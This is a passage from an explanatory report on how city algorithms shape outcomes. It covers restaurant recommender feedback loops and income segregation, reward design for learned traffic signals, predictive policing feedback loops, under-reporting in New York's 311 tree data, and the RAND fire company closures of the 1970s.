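Apps also influence where people go. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The simulation used the daily schedules of 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), taken from phone location records. Software chose where these people ate from places within a realistic distance that still had room. Every week for about three simulated years, the software retrained on the previous four months of visits, including those it had prompted.

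Weng and colleagues measured segregation by the people each resident shared venues with:

S = (2/3) × the sum over four income groups of |share of exposure − 1/4|

S is 0 for someone who meets all four groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one. If the shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, S is about 0.27. The average in Boston's real data was 0.291.

| Method in Boston | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation after three years | Venues without simulated visitors |
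|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own most visited venues | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| Venues similar to those already visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| Venues that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |

Across the four areas, 21 to 71 per cent of venues had no simulated visitors at the end. When Weng and colleagues trained the same software only once, the range was 5 to 30 per cent. A restaurant without visits for four months disappears from the training data, so the software stops recommending it, and the next round of data contains no visits to it either. Venues in quieter neighbourhoods were the most likely to disappear, and those in poorer neighbourhoods were slightly more likely to disappear than others.

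Retraining increased segregation when the software recommended people's own favourites and reduced it under the last two methods in the table. But those two methods brought people of different incomes together partly by sending everyone to the same places.

Companies usually test a recommender on past visits that it did not influence. A bad recommendation lowers the score in this test, but it never loses a restaurant customers or changes the next round of training data. Software also scores higher by predicting that people will return to familiar places, which is the habit that keeps income groups apart. In all four areas, the method with the best score produced the most segregation.

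Weng and colleagues then ranked less popular venues higher. In Boston, this reduced the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent. Segregation fell by 4 to 14 per cent under three of the four methods. Accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent, the only one of these effects that the usual test would measure.

A venue that no simulated resident visits can still have customers, because the simulated residents are a small sample and tens or hundreds of thousands of other people in the data keep visiting the same places as before. The main simulation also assumes that residents follow the software on every restaurant trip. When fewer residents did so in Boston, the methods still ranked in the same order for segregation. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

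### What a city can do without the model

Cornacchia and colleagues could not test Waze or Apple Maps, because neither offered a public way to request routes in bulk. A city could ask each company how many cars it sends down each street, hour by hour. The city also needs its own traffic counters, because no company tracks every car. A town like Leonia could apply its restriction in alternate weeks and count cars on the side streets and the main roads. Comparing the counts would show how much traffic the restriction moved and where that traffic went, even if the companies shared no data.

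**Road design.** A city can close a shortcut or slow its traffic, and the apps will stop recommending it once they measure the longer travel time. In the Swiss canton of Uri, apps send motorway traffic through villages when queues form at the Gotthard tunnel. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (Zeiter, Riehl and Kouvelas, 2026) reports that this traffic blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and that more than 3,000 people signed a petition for protection from it. The canton has since closed some motorway ramps and reduced speeds on the motorway.

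A city that wants to spread traffic out could lower speed limits on motorways and other major roads. In the 56-city study, simulated cuts of up to 50 per cent gave drivers in most cities a wider choice of good routes. Lower limits also make side streets relatively more attractive, so the city would have to protect residential streets separately, perhaps with signal timing that favours the main roads.

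In the two-road example, a toll worth ten minutes of a driver's time would produce the system optimum, because the short road's 20 minutes plus the toll would equal the long road's 30. If drivers value their time at $18 an hour, the toll is $3. But someone who values an hour at $9 would pay at most $1.50 to save ten minutes, so the short road would go mainly to people with more money. Carissimo and colleagues cite reviews that find that the benefits of road pricing exceed its costs, but that the benefits come mostly from people driving less, which depends on good public transport.

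**Agreements with the companies.** An app could avoid residential streets, limit how many cars it sends down any one road, or update its advice more gradually. It could also have drivers take turns on the faster route. If each driver in the two-road example got the short road one day in three, everyone would average 26.7 minutes instead of 30. But on the other two days, a competing app could offer the same driver a journey ten minutes shorter. A company that cooperates alone risks losing its users, so a city would need every major app to accept the same limits. Waze voluntarily helped Leonia by showing a legal restriction on its map, which is much easier than asking users to accept a slower route.

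## Traffic signals timed by software

A city controls its own traffic signals, whereas it can only ask a navigation company to change its advice. Better timing can get more cars through a junction without building work. The timing also determines who waits, because a green light for one group means a red light for another.

### From past counts to phone traces

A timing plan has three main settings. The cycle is the time needed to give every movement through the junction a turn, the split divides the green time among those movements, and the offset is the time between the start of green at one junction and at the next. A well-chosen offset lets a group of cars pass through several junctions in a row on green.

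Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes the main types of signal. Fixed-time signals follow schedules based on manual car counts. Actuated signals adjust timing when detectors, usually under the road, sense a car. Adaptive signals use sensors and algorithms to follow traffic across several junctions. Aleksandar Stevanovic, an engineer at the University of Pittsburgh, told the magazine that only 4 to 5 per cent of American signals are adaptive. The most widely used systems cost tens of thousands of dollars per junction.

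Google's Green Light project infers a junction's current timing from where Google Maps users slow down and stop, so it needs no new sensors. It then sends suggested changes to the city's engineers.

A fixed-time plan assumes that traffic stays as it was when someone counted it, which is a very simple model of behaviour. Such a plan can be badly out of date, but replacing it does not always help. Google Research's *Green Light* summarises a study of more than 9,900 junctions in ten cities over more than 40 days, in which many changes to the cycle time increased delay.

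### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a signal controller learns by trial and error. At each step, it receives a description of the traffic, chooses an action, such as extending the green light, and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for the result. It learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Its early choices are close to random, so developers train it in a simulator.

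*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of reinforcement learning for groups of junctions. About a quarter rewarded only short queues. Others used delay, waiting time, speed or the number of vehicles served. One used pressure, the difference in traffic density between the lanes entering a junction and those leaving it, which discourages the controller from giving a green light to cars whose exit lanes are full. Only two of the 44 studies included pedestrians in the reward.

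Zhang and colleagues' own reward counts people:

r_t = −(w_veh × Σ_i N_i,t^veh + w_ped × Σ_j N_j,t^ped)

Here N_i,t^veh is the number of people in delayed vehicle i at time t, and N_j,t^ped is the number of pedestrians waiting at junction j. A vehicle is delayed if it is moving at less than 5 kilometres an hour. Both weights, w_veh and w_ped, are 1, so each person counts equally. The penalty, added up second by second, is the total time people spend waiting.

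In a simulated off-peak period on a Melbourne corridor, this controller delayed vehicles by an average of 98 seconds and pedestrians by 77. A fixed plan that coordinated the green lights for cars delayed vehicles by 140 seconds and pedestrians by 316. Another learned controller cut pedestrian delay to 46 seconds, but vehicle delay rose to 156 seconds and the total delay to people was 45 per cent higher. Zhang and colleagues think their controller favoured vehicles because far more people were travelling in them than on foot.

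Learned signal controllers may reduce delays less on real streets than in simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found 11 to 32 per cent less delay than with well-tuned actuated signals, but tested only one simulated junction. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in another, which they altered to represent the real world. Performance fell with every type of alteration. It fell most when the signals took 20 to 60 seconds to carry out a command, a problem similar to the late meter readings on Bornholm.

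### A bus, ten cars and 15 pedestrians

Vehicle delay is the total time that vehicles wait, and person delay is the total time that people wait. The two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a bus with 40 passengers, ten cars with only their drivers and 15 pedestrians are all waiting at a junction, and each group needs its own stage. The cars need 25 seconds, the bus 10 and the pedestrians 20, including the time to change the lights. For simplicity, this example counts each group's delay only until its stage begins and leaves out the bus driver.

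| What the controller minimises | Order | Vehicle delay (vehicle-seconds) | Actual person delay (person-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle delay | Cars, bus, pedestrians | 25 | 1,525 |
| Person delay, counting everyone | Bus, pedestrians, cars | 300 | 450 |
| Person delay, counting the pedestrians as one person | Bus, cars, pedestrians | 100 | 625 |

The controller serves the cars first when it minimises vehicle delay, because the bus is only one vehicle, but serves the bus first when it minimises person delay. The bus then needs no special priority. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) notes the same feature in its own reward, which counts each traveller equally.

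The third row shows what can happen when the only pedestrian detector is a push button. One press shows that somebody is waiting, but not how many people are. In this example the pedestrians should go before the cars if there are more than eight of them, so a controller that counts 15 pedestrians as one wrongly lets the cars go first. It calculates a person delay of 135 person-seconds, but the actual delay is 625. If nobody presses the button, or it is broken, many signals would skip the crossing stage, and the growing delay would never appear in the data.

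Levinson (2026), in *Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories*, explains that Sydney's signals record the first pedestrian call but not later arrivals. The number of pedestrians can still be estimated because someone tends to press the button sooner at a busy crossing. Using a calibrated model, Levinson estimated that pedestrians crossed 331,729 times at 174 sites on one day in 2018.

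*Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?* (Levinson, 2026) compares delays for pedestrians and vehicles at 168 junctions. Pedestrians would wait an average of 39.8 seconds per crossing if they all obeyed the signal, compared with 10.4 seconds per vehicle. The pedestrian estimate falls to 29.8 seconds when based on how people actually crossed, presumably because some cross before the walk signal. A controller that rewarded low pedestrian delay could therefore register people crossing against the lights as an improvement.

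Levinson's results show that counting people does not always help pedestrians. At 95 sites, aiming to answer the first pedestrian call within 30 seconds would save 440 pedestrian-hours but add 886 vehicle-hours of delay, or about 1,063 person-hours at 1.2 people per vehicle. The change is worthwhile only if a minute of a pedestrian's waiting counts more than 2.42 times as much as a minute of a vehicle occupant's. A city could defend such a weight, since pedestrians wait in the rain and long waits tempt them to cross on red, but traffic data cannot determine it. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of pedestrians, so it omits anyone who would walk if the waits were shorter.

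### What cities have measured

Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, calculates signal timings instead of learning them from rewards. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Real-Time Adaptive Traffic Signal Control for Urban Road Networks*, each signal computes its own timing from the vehicles arriving and those expected from neighbouring signals. The first test was a before-and-after study of nine Pittsburgh junctions. A later evaluation of 23 junctions compared traffic with the system on and off, which is a better test because the streets and drivers' habits differ less between the two conditions. Cars stopped less often and journey times became more reliable, though midday speeds fell in one direction on one street.

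These results concerned cars. Mobility Lab reports that early in the deployment, pedestrians complained of endless waits at signals optimised for cars. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes a later upgrade, requested by the city, that coordinated the system with walk signals to give pedestrians significantly more time to cross.

Alibaba's City Brain in Hangzhou uses camera video and the positions of cars and buses to coordinate traffic signals. CNN (2019) reported that it controlled more than 1,000 signals and that Hangzhou had fallen from fifth to 57th in a ranking of China's most congested cities, which Alibaba attributed to the system. The ranking is weak evidence, because a city can also fall when traffic gets worse elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* gives a more specific result for the Xiaoshan district but does not compare it with results from similar roads.

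Google's headline figure for Green Light comes from its own before-and-after analysis of tests in 2022 and 2023, according to the company's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*. The emissions savings are modelled. Boston's results are more independent because the traffic data company INRIX took part in the evaluation, but the City of Boston's *Project Green Light* page lists Google and the city's own traffic centre as partners in that evaluation.

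| System | Goal | Reported gain | Who measured it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surtrac, 23 junctions in Pittsburgh | Smoother traffic through each junction | Fewer stops; faster westbound traffic at peak times | Evaluators, with help from the developers | System on and off |
| City Brain, Xiaoshan | Preventing or easing gridlock | Speed up 15%, journeys 3 minutes shorter | Alibaba Cloud | Not stated |
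| Green Light, early tests | Fewer stops for cars | Up to 30% fewer stops | Google | Before and after |
| Green Light, Boston | Fewer stops and less delay | 20% fewer stops and 13.5% less delay on average | INRIX, Google and the City of Boston | Retimed junctions, apparently before and after |

Recent Chinese reports have similar weaknesses. Qianlong's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that speeds rose by about 21 per cent at 13 Beijing junctions after software began adjusting the green times, but it names no independent evaluator or comparison group. For another Beijing system, ITU's *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* gives a 15.6 per cent rise in speed and a 32.5 per cent fall in travel time. That rise in speed would cut travel time on the same journeys by only about 13.5 per cent, so the two figures probably measure different things.

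The measured improvement depends on the old signal timings as well as the software. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan, who tested a system based on data from General Motors cars, told Scientific American that his results looked good because the town's fixed timings were out of date. Most of the 70 junctions behind Google's results also lacked adaptive signals. Green Light chooses junctions where it expects a large improvement, and if it picks one after an unusually bad month, traffic there would probably improve even without new timings.

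Green Light's test sites also avoided bus lanes, cycle lanes and busy pedestrian crossings. In Manchester, engineers often ignored Green Light's suggestions because they had timed signals to favour buses or keep commuters off residential streets. Seattle reversed one change that had brought no net benefit. A fully automatic system with the same goal of reducing stops might have undone Manchester's policy and recorded fewer stops.

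### When faster roads attract more traffic

Shorter waits can attract drivers from parallel streets within days, or within minutes if an app redirects them. Over months and years, people may also drive more often, travel further or stop taking the bus, and this additional driving is called induced demand.

A simple queueing model shows how much it could matter. If cars arrive at random, the average time each spends at a junction is roughly

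3,600 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) seconds

with both quantities in cars per hour. With a capacity of 1,000 and 900 arrivals, the average is 36 seconds. Better timing that raises capacity by 5 per cent cuts this to 24 seconds. If 50 more cars an hour then arrive, the average returns to 36 seconds. The additional drivers benefit, but the original ones have lost their time saving, and total emissions may be higher than before.

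There is little direct evidence that signal projects induce demand for travel. *Assessing the effectiveness of demand-management-technology in reducing CO2 from urban passenger transportation* modelled the Chinese city of Lanzhou up to 2030 and projected that relieving congestion would also stimulate travel, which would limit the effect on emissions. At one junction in Shanghai, traffic rose by 3.3 per cent and speeds by 14.4 per cent after software retimed the signals, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025). The additional cars could reflect ordinary growth, the season or drivers switching from nearby streets. Counts on those streets would help to separate new trips from diverted ones.

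How long a trial must run depends on how quickly people respond. Suppose the 50 additional cars, an increase of 5.6 per cent, appear gradually, half of them in the first year. Suppose also that the city compares 40 retimed junctions with 40 similar ones, and that changes in traffic vary between junctions with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The standard error of the comparison is then about 1.1 percentage points.

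| Time since retiming | Induced traffic | Size relative to the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 6 months | 1.6% | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 2.8% | 2.5 |

Under these assumptions, a trial needs about a year to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and a full year also lets the city compare the same seasons. The 21 per cent speed gain in Beijing was based on 13 junctions. With that many in each group, the one-year effect would be only 1.4 standard errors. A slower response would require a longer trial.

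Google Research sends cities an impact report two weeks after a change and continues monitoring. Two weeks is long enough to detect a serious mistake in the timing but far too short to detect people changing how they travel. Vancouver's trial of Green Light could be long enough for that, since it runs from July 2026 to the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). But Google will measure the results, using stops, traffic flow and estimated emissions as its stated measures. To detect changes in how people travel, the city would need its own counts of total traffic, bus passengers and pedestrians.

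### Limits the software cannot override

The ordinary signal controller enforces fixed rules, such as never giving two crossing streams of traffic a green light together. It ignores any command that breaks these rules, so engineers do not rely on a learned controller to learn them. In the Melbourne simulation, for example, every green light lasted at least 10 seconds, followed by 3 seconds of amber and 2 seconds with all lights red.

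Pedestrians need a separate minimum green time. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second takes 12.5 seconds to cross a 15-metre road, and someone walking at 0.8 metres a second takes almost 19. A minimum suitable for cars could leave either of them in the middle of the road.

A conflict monitor is a separate device that checks the power reaching the lamps. If it detects conflicting green lights, whether from a software error or a wiring fault, it switches the junction to flashing signals. When detectors or communications fail, the controller can fall back on a stored fixed-time plan, which keeps the junction working but may serve pedestrians poorly.

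These limits need not reduce performance much. In some of Al Rafi and colleagues' tests, the rules blocked about 43 per cent of the possible changes between signal stages, yet such restrictions caused some of the smallest losses. Performance improved when the software replaced each forbidden choice with the legal one it ranked highest. Training for the wrong goal was harder to correct. Controllers trained on an ordinary traffic reward but judged on a mix of efficiency, emissions, safety and fairness did worse on every network than controllers trained for that mix. Two of the three remedies tested made the results even worse.

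A conflict monitor cannot detect a bad goal because all the lights may be working correctly. In the bus example, all three orders satisfy the same minimum times and never show conflicting greens. A badly chosen goal can still contribute to a collision, because the monitor cannot stop a pedestrian who gives up waiting and crosses on red.

Adding a maximum wait for pedestrians would not correct the goal either. With a limit of 30 seconds, the controller that minimises vehicle delay would serve the cars first, then the pedestrians and finally the bus. The pedestrians would wait 25 seconds instead of 35, but the bus would wait 45 seconds instead of 25, and total person delay would rise from 1,525 person-seconds to 2,175.

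## Sending police, inspectors and fire crews where past records point

City records of crime, fallen trees and fires include only the incidents that officials find or residents report. A district with few records may have few problems, or it may have few patrols or residents who seldom call. If a city sends its officials wherever past records are densest, most of its new records will come from the same places.

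### One officer and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback loop with an urn. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The other district adds no ball that day because no officer is there to record crimes.

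Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value unrelated to crime, drawn at random from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the urn starts with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past drug incidents in two areas of Oakland, California, district A will almost certainly end up with between 57 and 66 per cent of patrols. A long record makes the result less random only by keeping it close to the starting split.

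Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. If a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent in B, B should get about 52 per cent of patrols, in proportion to its crime rate. Ensign and colleagues proved that its share approaches 100 per cent instead. Each patrol in B adds slightly more balls on average than a patrol in A, and the extra balls lead to more patrols in B.

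The proof concerns the long run, which can take extremely long to arrive. On average, the number of A's balls grows in proportion to the number of B's balls raised to the power 10/11. Starting from 100 of each, B would reach 90 per cent of patrols only when the urn held about three trillion balls. If B had twice A's crime rate, about 9,000 would be enough. Software that discards old records concentrates patrols sooner, because each new record carries more weight. When Ensign and colleagues removed 1 per cent of the balls each day and used estimated rates of drug use in the two Oakland areas, nearly all patrols went to the first area within 1,000 simulated days, although its fair share was 56.7 per cent.

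Residents' reports weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Let d be the rate at which patrols discover crimes in a district, r the rate at which residents report them, and w_d and w_r the weights on the two kinds of record. A's share of patrols, x, then settles where

x = (w_d d_A x + w_r r_A) / (w_d d_A x + w_d d_B (1 − x) + w_r (r_A + r_B))

With equal weights and the Oakland rates, x is about 60 per cent, close to the correct 56.7. But this assumes that residents everywhere report the same proportion of crimes. If the software used only residents' reports, there would be no feedback loop, but if A's residents reported three times as large a share of crimes as B's, A would still get 75 per cent of patrols even with equal crime.

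### Discarding some of the records

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards each crime record with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. Suppose district A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols, district B gets the other 100, and 10 per cent of patrols in each district find a crime. Police record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which on average leaves nine from each. This discards 82 of the 100 records. A city could instead keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of patrols.

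The method only filters the data going into the software, so a police department could use it without access to the code. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. The forecasts fluctuated wildly without the filter but stayed around the correct ratio with it, though they were still noisy.

The correction also relies on strong assumptions. Officers must find crime in proportion to how much there is, and their presence must not change the crime rate, although deterring crime is one of the main reasons to patrol. If officers search more people per patrol in A, they will find more drugs there, and the filter will not remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if records do not follow the true crime rate. A district with no patrols would have no discovered crimes for the filter to correct.

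### Oakland and Los Angeles

PredPol's model came from the study of earthquakes. It assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The predicted rate in region r at time t is

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the region's background rate, and the sum covers past incidents there at times t_i. The number θ sets how many further crimes each incident tends to trigger, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The formula uses no information about race or income, but its only input is the record of incidents.

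Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm to Oakland's drug crime records for 2010. According to The Markup's summary (2021), the software would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. The records could greatly exaggerate differences in drug use between areas. In figures that Ensign and colleagues took from the study, one area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, but their estimated rates of drug use were 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day.

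The Oakland study was a simulation, and Motherboard's *Minority Retort* describes why the city's police turned the software down. PredPol told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This defence is reasonable, since most records of burglary come from victims and so depend less on where officers patrol. The study is good evidence against using drug records to decide where to send police, but much weaker evidence against burglary forecasts.

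*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes the main field test, which covered burglary and car crime in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two in Kent, England. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such evidence, the volume of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles in Los Angeles was 7.4 per cent lower per 1,000 minutes of patrol when the software chose the locations than when crime analysts did, a statistically significant difference. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though the researchers included founders of PredPol.

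The Markup reports that the founders later examined arrests in Los Angeles and found about the same rate of arrests of people of colour whether the software or the analysts had chosen the locations. So the software did not appear to make the disparity worse, but if the analysts' choices already reflected biased records, the software could be just as biased.

### Cancellations, and what remains

Some police departments gave up the software because it did not help them enough. Motherboard reports that Milpitas, California, dropped PredPol in 2014 and that nearby Richmond later cancelled its contract. Police there doubted that knowing where a crime might happen was enough to prevent it. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing that June.

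In 2023 the journalists Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu compared 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5 per cent, matched. Even a good forecast could score low on this measure, because the predictions covered small areas during single shifts, when most kinds of crime are rare. If the worst block in a city had a burglary once in every 200 shifts, a forecast that always named that block would be right only 0.5 per cent of the time. A fairer test would compare the software with a simple map of past burglaries. Even so, officers who find nothing on more than 99 per cent of their visits have little reason to follow the forecasts.

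The company closed at the end of 2023, but place-based prediction continues. In August 2025 the British government announced £4 million for an AI map of where crime is likely to occur, which it wants in operation by 2030. In the United States, R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* describes the approach as promising if police confirm that their tools work and add safeguards. The Los Angeles result supports further trials, but it is weak evidence that a different product will work in a different city.

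### Fallen trees that nobody reports

Inspectors depend on residents' reports even more than police do. New York's 311 service receives over 3 million reports a year about problems such as potholes and fallen trees. If residents of one neighbourhood report fewer fallen trees than residents of another, the city cannot tell from the totals whether fewer trees fell there or residents were less likely to report them.

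Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate the two by using repeat reports of the same incident. The first report proves that the tree is down. The rate at which further reports arrive then shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report such a problem. If reports arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the average delay between the tree falling and the first report is 1/λ. The simplest estimate is

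λ = number of repeat reports ÷ total time observed

The observation period for each incident starts at the first report and ends when the city inspects or repairs the tree, or after a fixed limit, such as 100 days. If a neighbourhood has 20 repeat reports over a combined 200 days, λ is 0.1 a day, and a fallen tree waits an average of ten days for its first report. The 20 excludes first reports because every incident in the data has one by definition. The end point also matters, because if the period ended just before the second report, the count would always be zero.

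Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about New York street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. This version accounted for the type of problem and removed repeat reports by the same person. Reports of similar incidents came in three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens. People reported hazards sooner than minor problems. They also reported problems faster in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer or whiter, or had more college graduates.

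A threefold difference in reporting rates also affects how many incidents residents report at all. Suppose every problem lasts 30 days. With λ at 0.1, residents report 95 per cent of problems at least once, but with a third of that rate they report only 63 per cent. If each neighbourhood had 100 fallen branches, a model fitted to the records would estimate a third fewer in the neighbourhood with the lower rate.

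The method can make residents of neighbourhoods with active community groups look slower to report than they are. These groups sometimes clear a tree without telling the city, and the method keeps counting time after there is nothing left to report. However, Liu and colleagues also checked their estimates using storms, when the city knows roughly when trees fell. They found similar disparities in more than 900,000 reports from Chicago.

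New York's parks department, which took part in the research, uses the estimates in its operational decisions. A department could, for example, rank inspections by the estimated time since the tree fell instead of the time since someone reported it.

### The square root of the area

Fire departments have more complete records, because people report most building fires. But New York's fire department ran into trouble in the 1970s because of what it chose to measure. Alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the number of firefighters hardly changed. The city brought in RAND, a research organisation known for its military work, and together they set up the New York City-RAND Institute.

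Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, give the modellers' account. Kolesar had been a member of the team. They call response time the "key proxy" for the department's performance. The team's most useful result was that the average distance to the nearest available fire company, a crew with its vehicle, falls with the square root of the number of companies. The model estimated

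response time = k × √(A / (C − U))

where A is the size of the area, C the number of companies there, U the number already busy, and k a constant that depends on their speed.

Wallace and Wallace are the best-known critics. Their *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (2017), an extract from their 1998 book, describes how RAND sorted neighbourhoods into seven classes of fire hazard and tried to equalise response times within each class. An area with faster responses than others in its class could lose a fire company. UFOA, the fire officers' union, describes the rule the same way.

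Many areas had fast responses because the department had put extra companies where there were many fires, so the rule may be less fair than it seems. Suppose two districts in the same class each cover four square miles, and k is 2. The quiet district has five companies and the busy one has nine.

| Situation | Companies available | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet district, on average | 4 of 5 | 2.0 minutes |
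| Busy district, on average | 6 of 9 | 1.6 minutes |
| Busy district after one closure, on average | 5 of 8 | 1.8 minutes |
| Busy district on a bad evening | 2 of 9 | 2.8 minutes |
| Busy district on a bad evening, after one closure | 1 of 8 | 4.0 minutes |

On average, the busy district still looks better protected after losing a company. But on a bad evening, when more fires are burning, its response time rises by 41 per cent. The Wallaces say RAND calculated separate averages for peak hours but never used the lowest number of companies likely to be available.

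The Wallaces also object to the data. The team timed about 2,000 trips by 15 units. Eleven of the units were in Lower Manhattan, and none were engines. *Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) concluded from a field experiment that traffic and the time of day had only minor effects on speed. They reply that the fire department's own earlier timings had shown the opposite. Green and Kolesar say that later work in other cities confirmed the travel-time model.

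A more basic problem is that the model counted response time only until the fire company reached the alarm box. According to the Wallaces, getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. They quote a memo in which Ed Ignall, one of the modellers, asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing distances with fire damage. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) made this comparison for 115,000 fires, after most of the closures. It estimated that only 3 to 7 per cent of fires were already serious when the department sent the first company, so a quick response could usually still make a difference.

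### The closures and the fires that followed

In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. It also began to send fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious in areas with many fires. Further cuts followed as the city ran out of money. By 1978 it had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Green and Kolesar say the firefighters' union and affected neighbourhoods challenged the closures in court, and that the analysis helped the city win.

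The Wallaces argue that the cuts set off an epidemic of fires. In their account, fires that crews reached too late destroyed more homes, landlords abandoned nearby buildings, and the decay spread from block to block. They say most of the companies cut had served poor, minority neighbourhoods, and the few the city later restored were mainly in racially mixed areas with better prospects.

The modellers answered in 1980 with *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, which complains that the Wallaces had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years. Green and Kolesar mainly defend the models by arguing that the mayor's office had demanded cuts and the models identified those likely to do the least harm. They accept that politics also influenced the choices. Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*,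 defends John O'Hagan, the fire chief at the time and apparently a relative, against a later book that blamed him. She stresses that RAND supplied tools and took no part in the decisions. But *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times*, published by RAND in 1974, states that recent changes in the number and location of companies were based partly on RAND's analysis.

Wolfe also points out that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the city added many companies in the late 1960s, before the cuts began. She also cites figures from the modellers' side showing that deaths per building fire fell from 0.0061 in 1958–1971 to 0.0054 in 1972–1978. These don't rebut the Wallaces' argument either, because if the closures caused more fires, total deaths could rise while deaths per fire fell.

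The timing is harder for the Wallaces to explain. Alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, four years before the first closures. Building fires fell from 56,810 in 1976 to 44,670 in 1978, according to the fire department annual reports that Wolfe cites, although the city had not restored most of the lost companies.

Insurance may also explain the fires. After the riots of the 1960s, many states set up plans that guaranteed fire insurance in poor neighbourhoods, sometimes for more than a building was worth. Ansfield's *Fighting Fire* argues that landlords burned their own buildings for the payouts. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) studies how these plans affected urban neighbourhoods. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* cites a Federal Reserve study that attributes to the plans 13,000 extra fires in New York State in a single year. Even if all of these had been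 in New York City, they would equal only about a quarter of the city's building fires in 1975. Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns* reports that arson in the Bronx declined after 1977, as the city prosecuted more cases, the state let local governments take unpaid taxes out of insurance payouts, and insurers checked buildings more carefully.

The Wallaces maintain that proven arson never made up more than a small share of fires. But investigators examined only some fires, and one fire chief Wolfe cites estimated that 25 to 40 per cent of building fires were deliberate.

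Arson and the closures could also have made each other worse, since a fire that a landlord starts spreads further if the nearest company is busy. The closures probably increased the damage in some neighbourhoods, but there is much less evidence that they were the main cause of the fires. Response time was a reasonable guide to protection while the department placed companies where the fires were, but it became a worse one when the city used it to decide which companies to close, an example of Goodhart's law. Comparing fire damage on blocks that lost a nearby company with damage on similar blocks that kept theirs, during the same years, would give a better estimate of the harm than either side's citywide totals.

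## What regulators in New York, the European Union and Britain require

Critics and defenders of New York's fire models argued for decades over what the models had measured and how far the city had relied on them. Regulators can make such disputes easier to settle by requiring organisations to disclose the software they use, and New York State has begun with this approach. The European Union has written rules for the software itself, and Britain plans to license companies that control household electricity demand.

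Malfunctions are the easiest failures to regulate because somebody usually notices them. Rules that deal only with malfunctions would have missed the car chargers that created new peaks at night, which worked as their designers intended, and the formula that overpaid paper mills in Maine, which contained no arithmetic errors.

### New York's inventory

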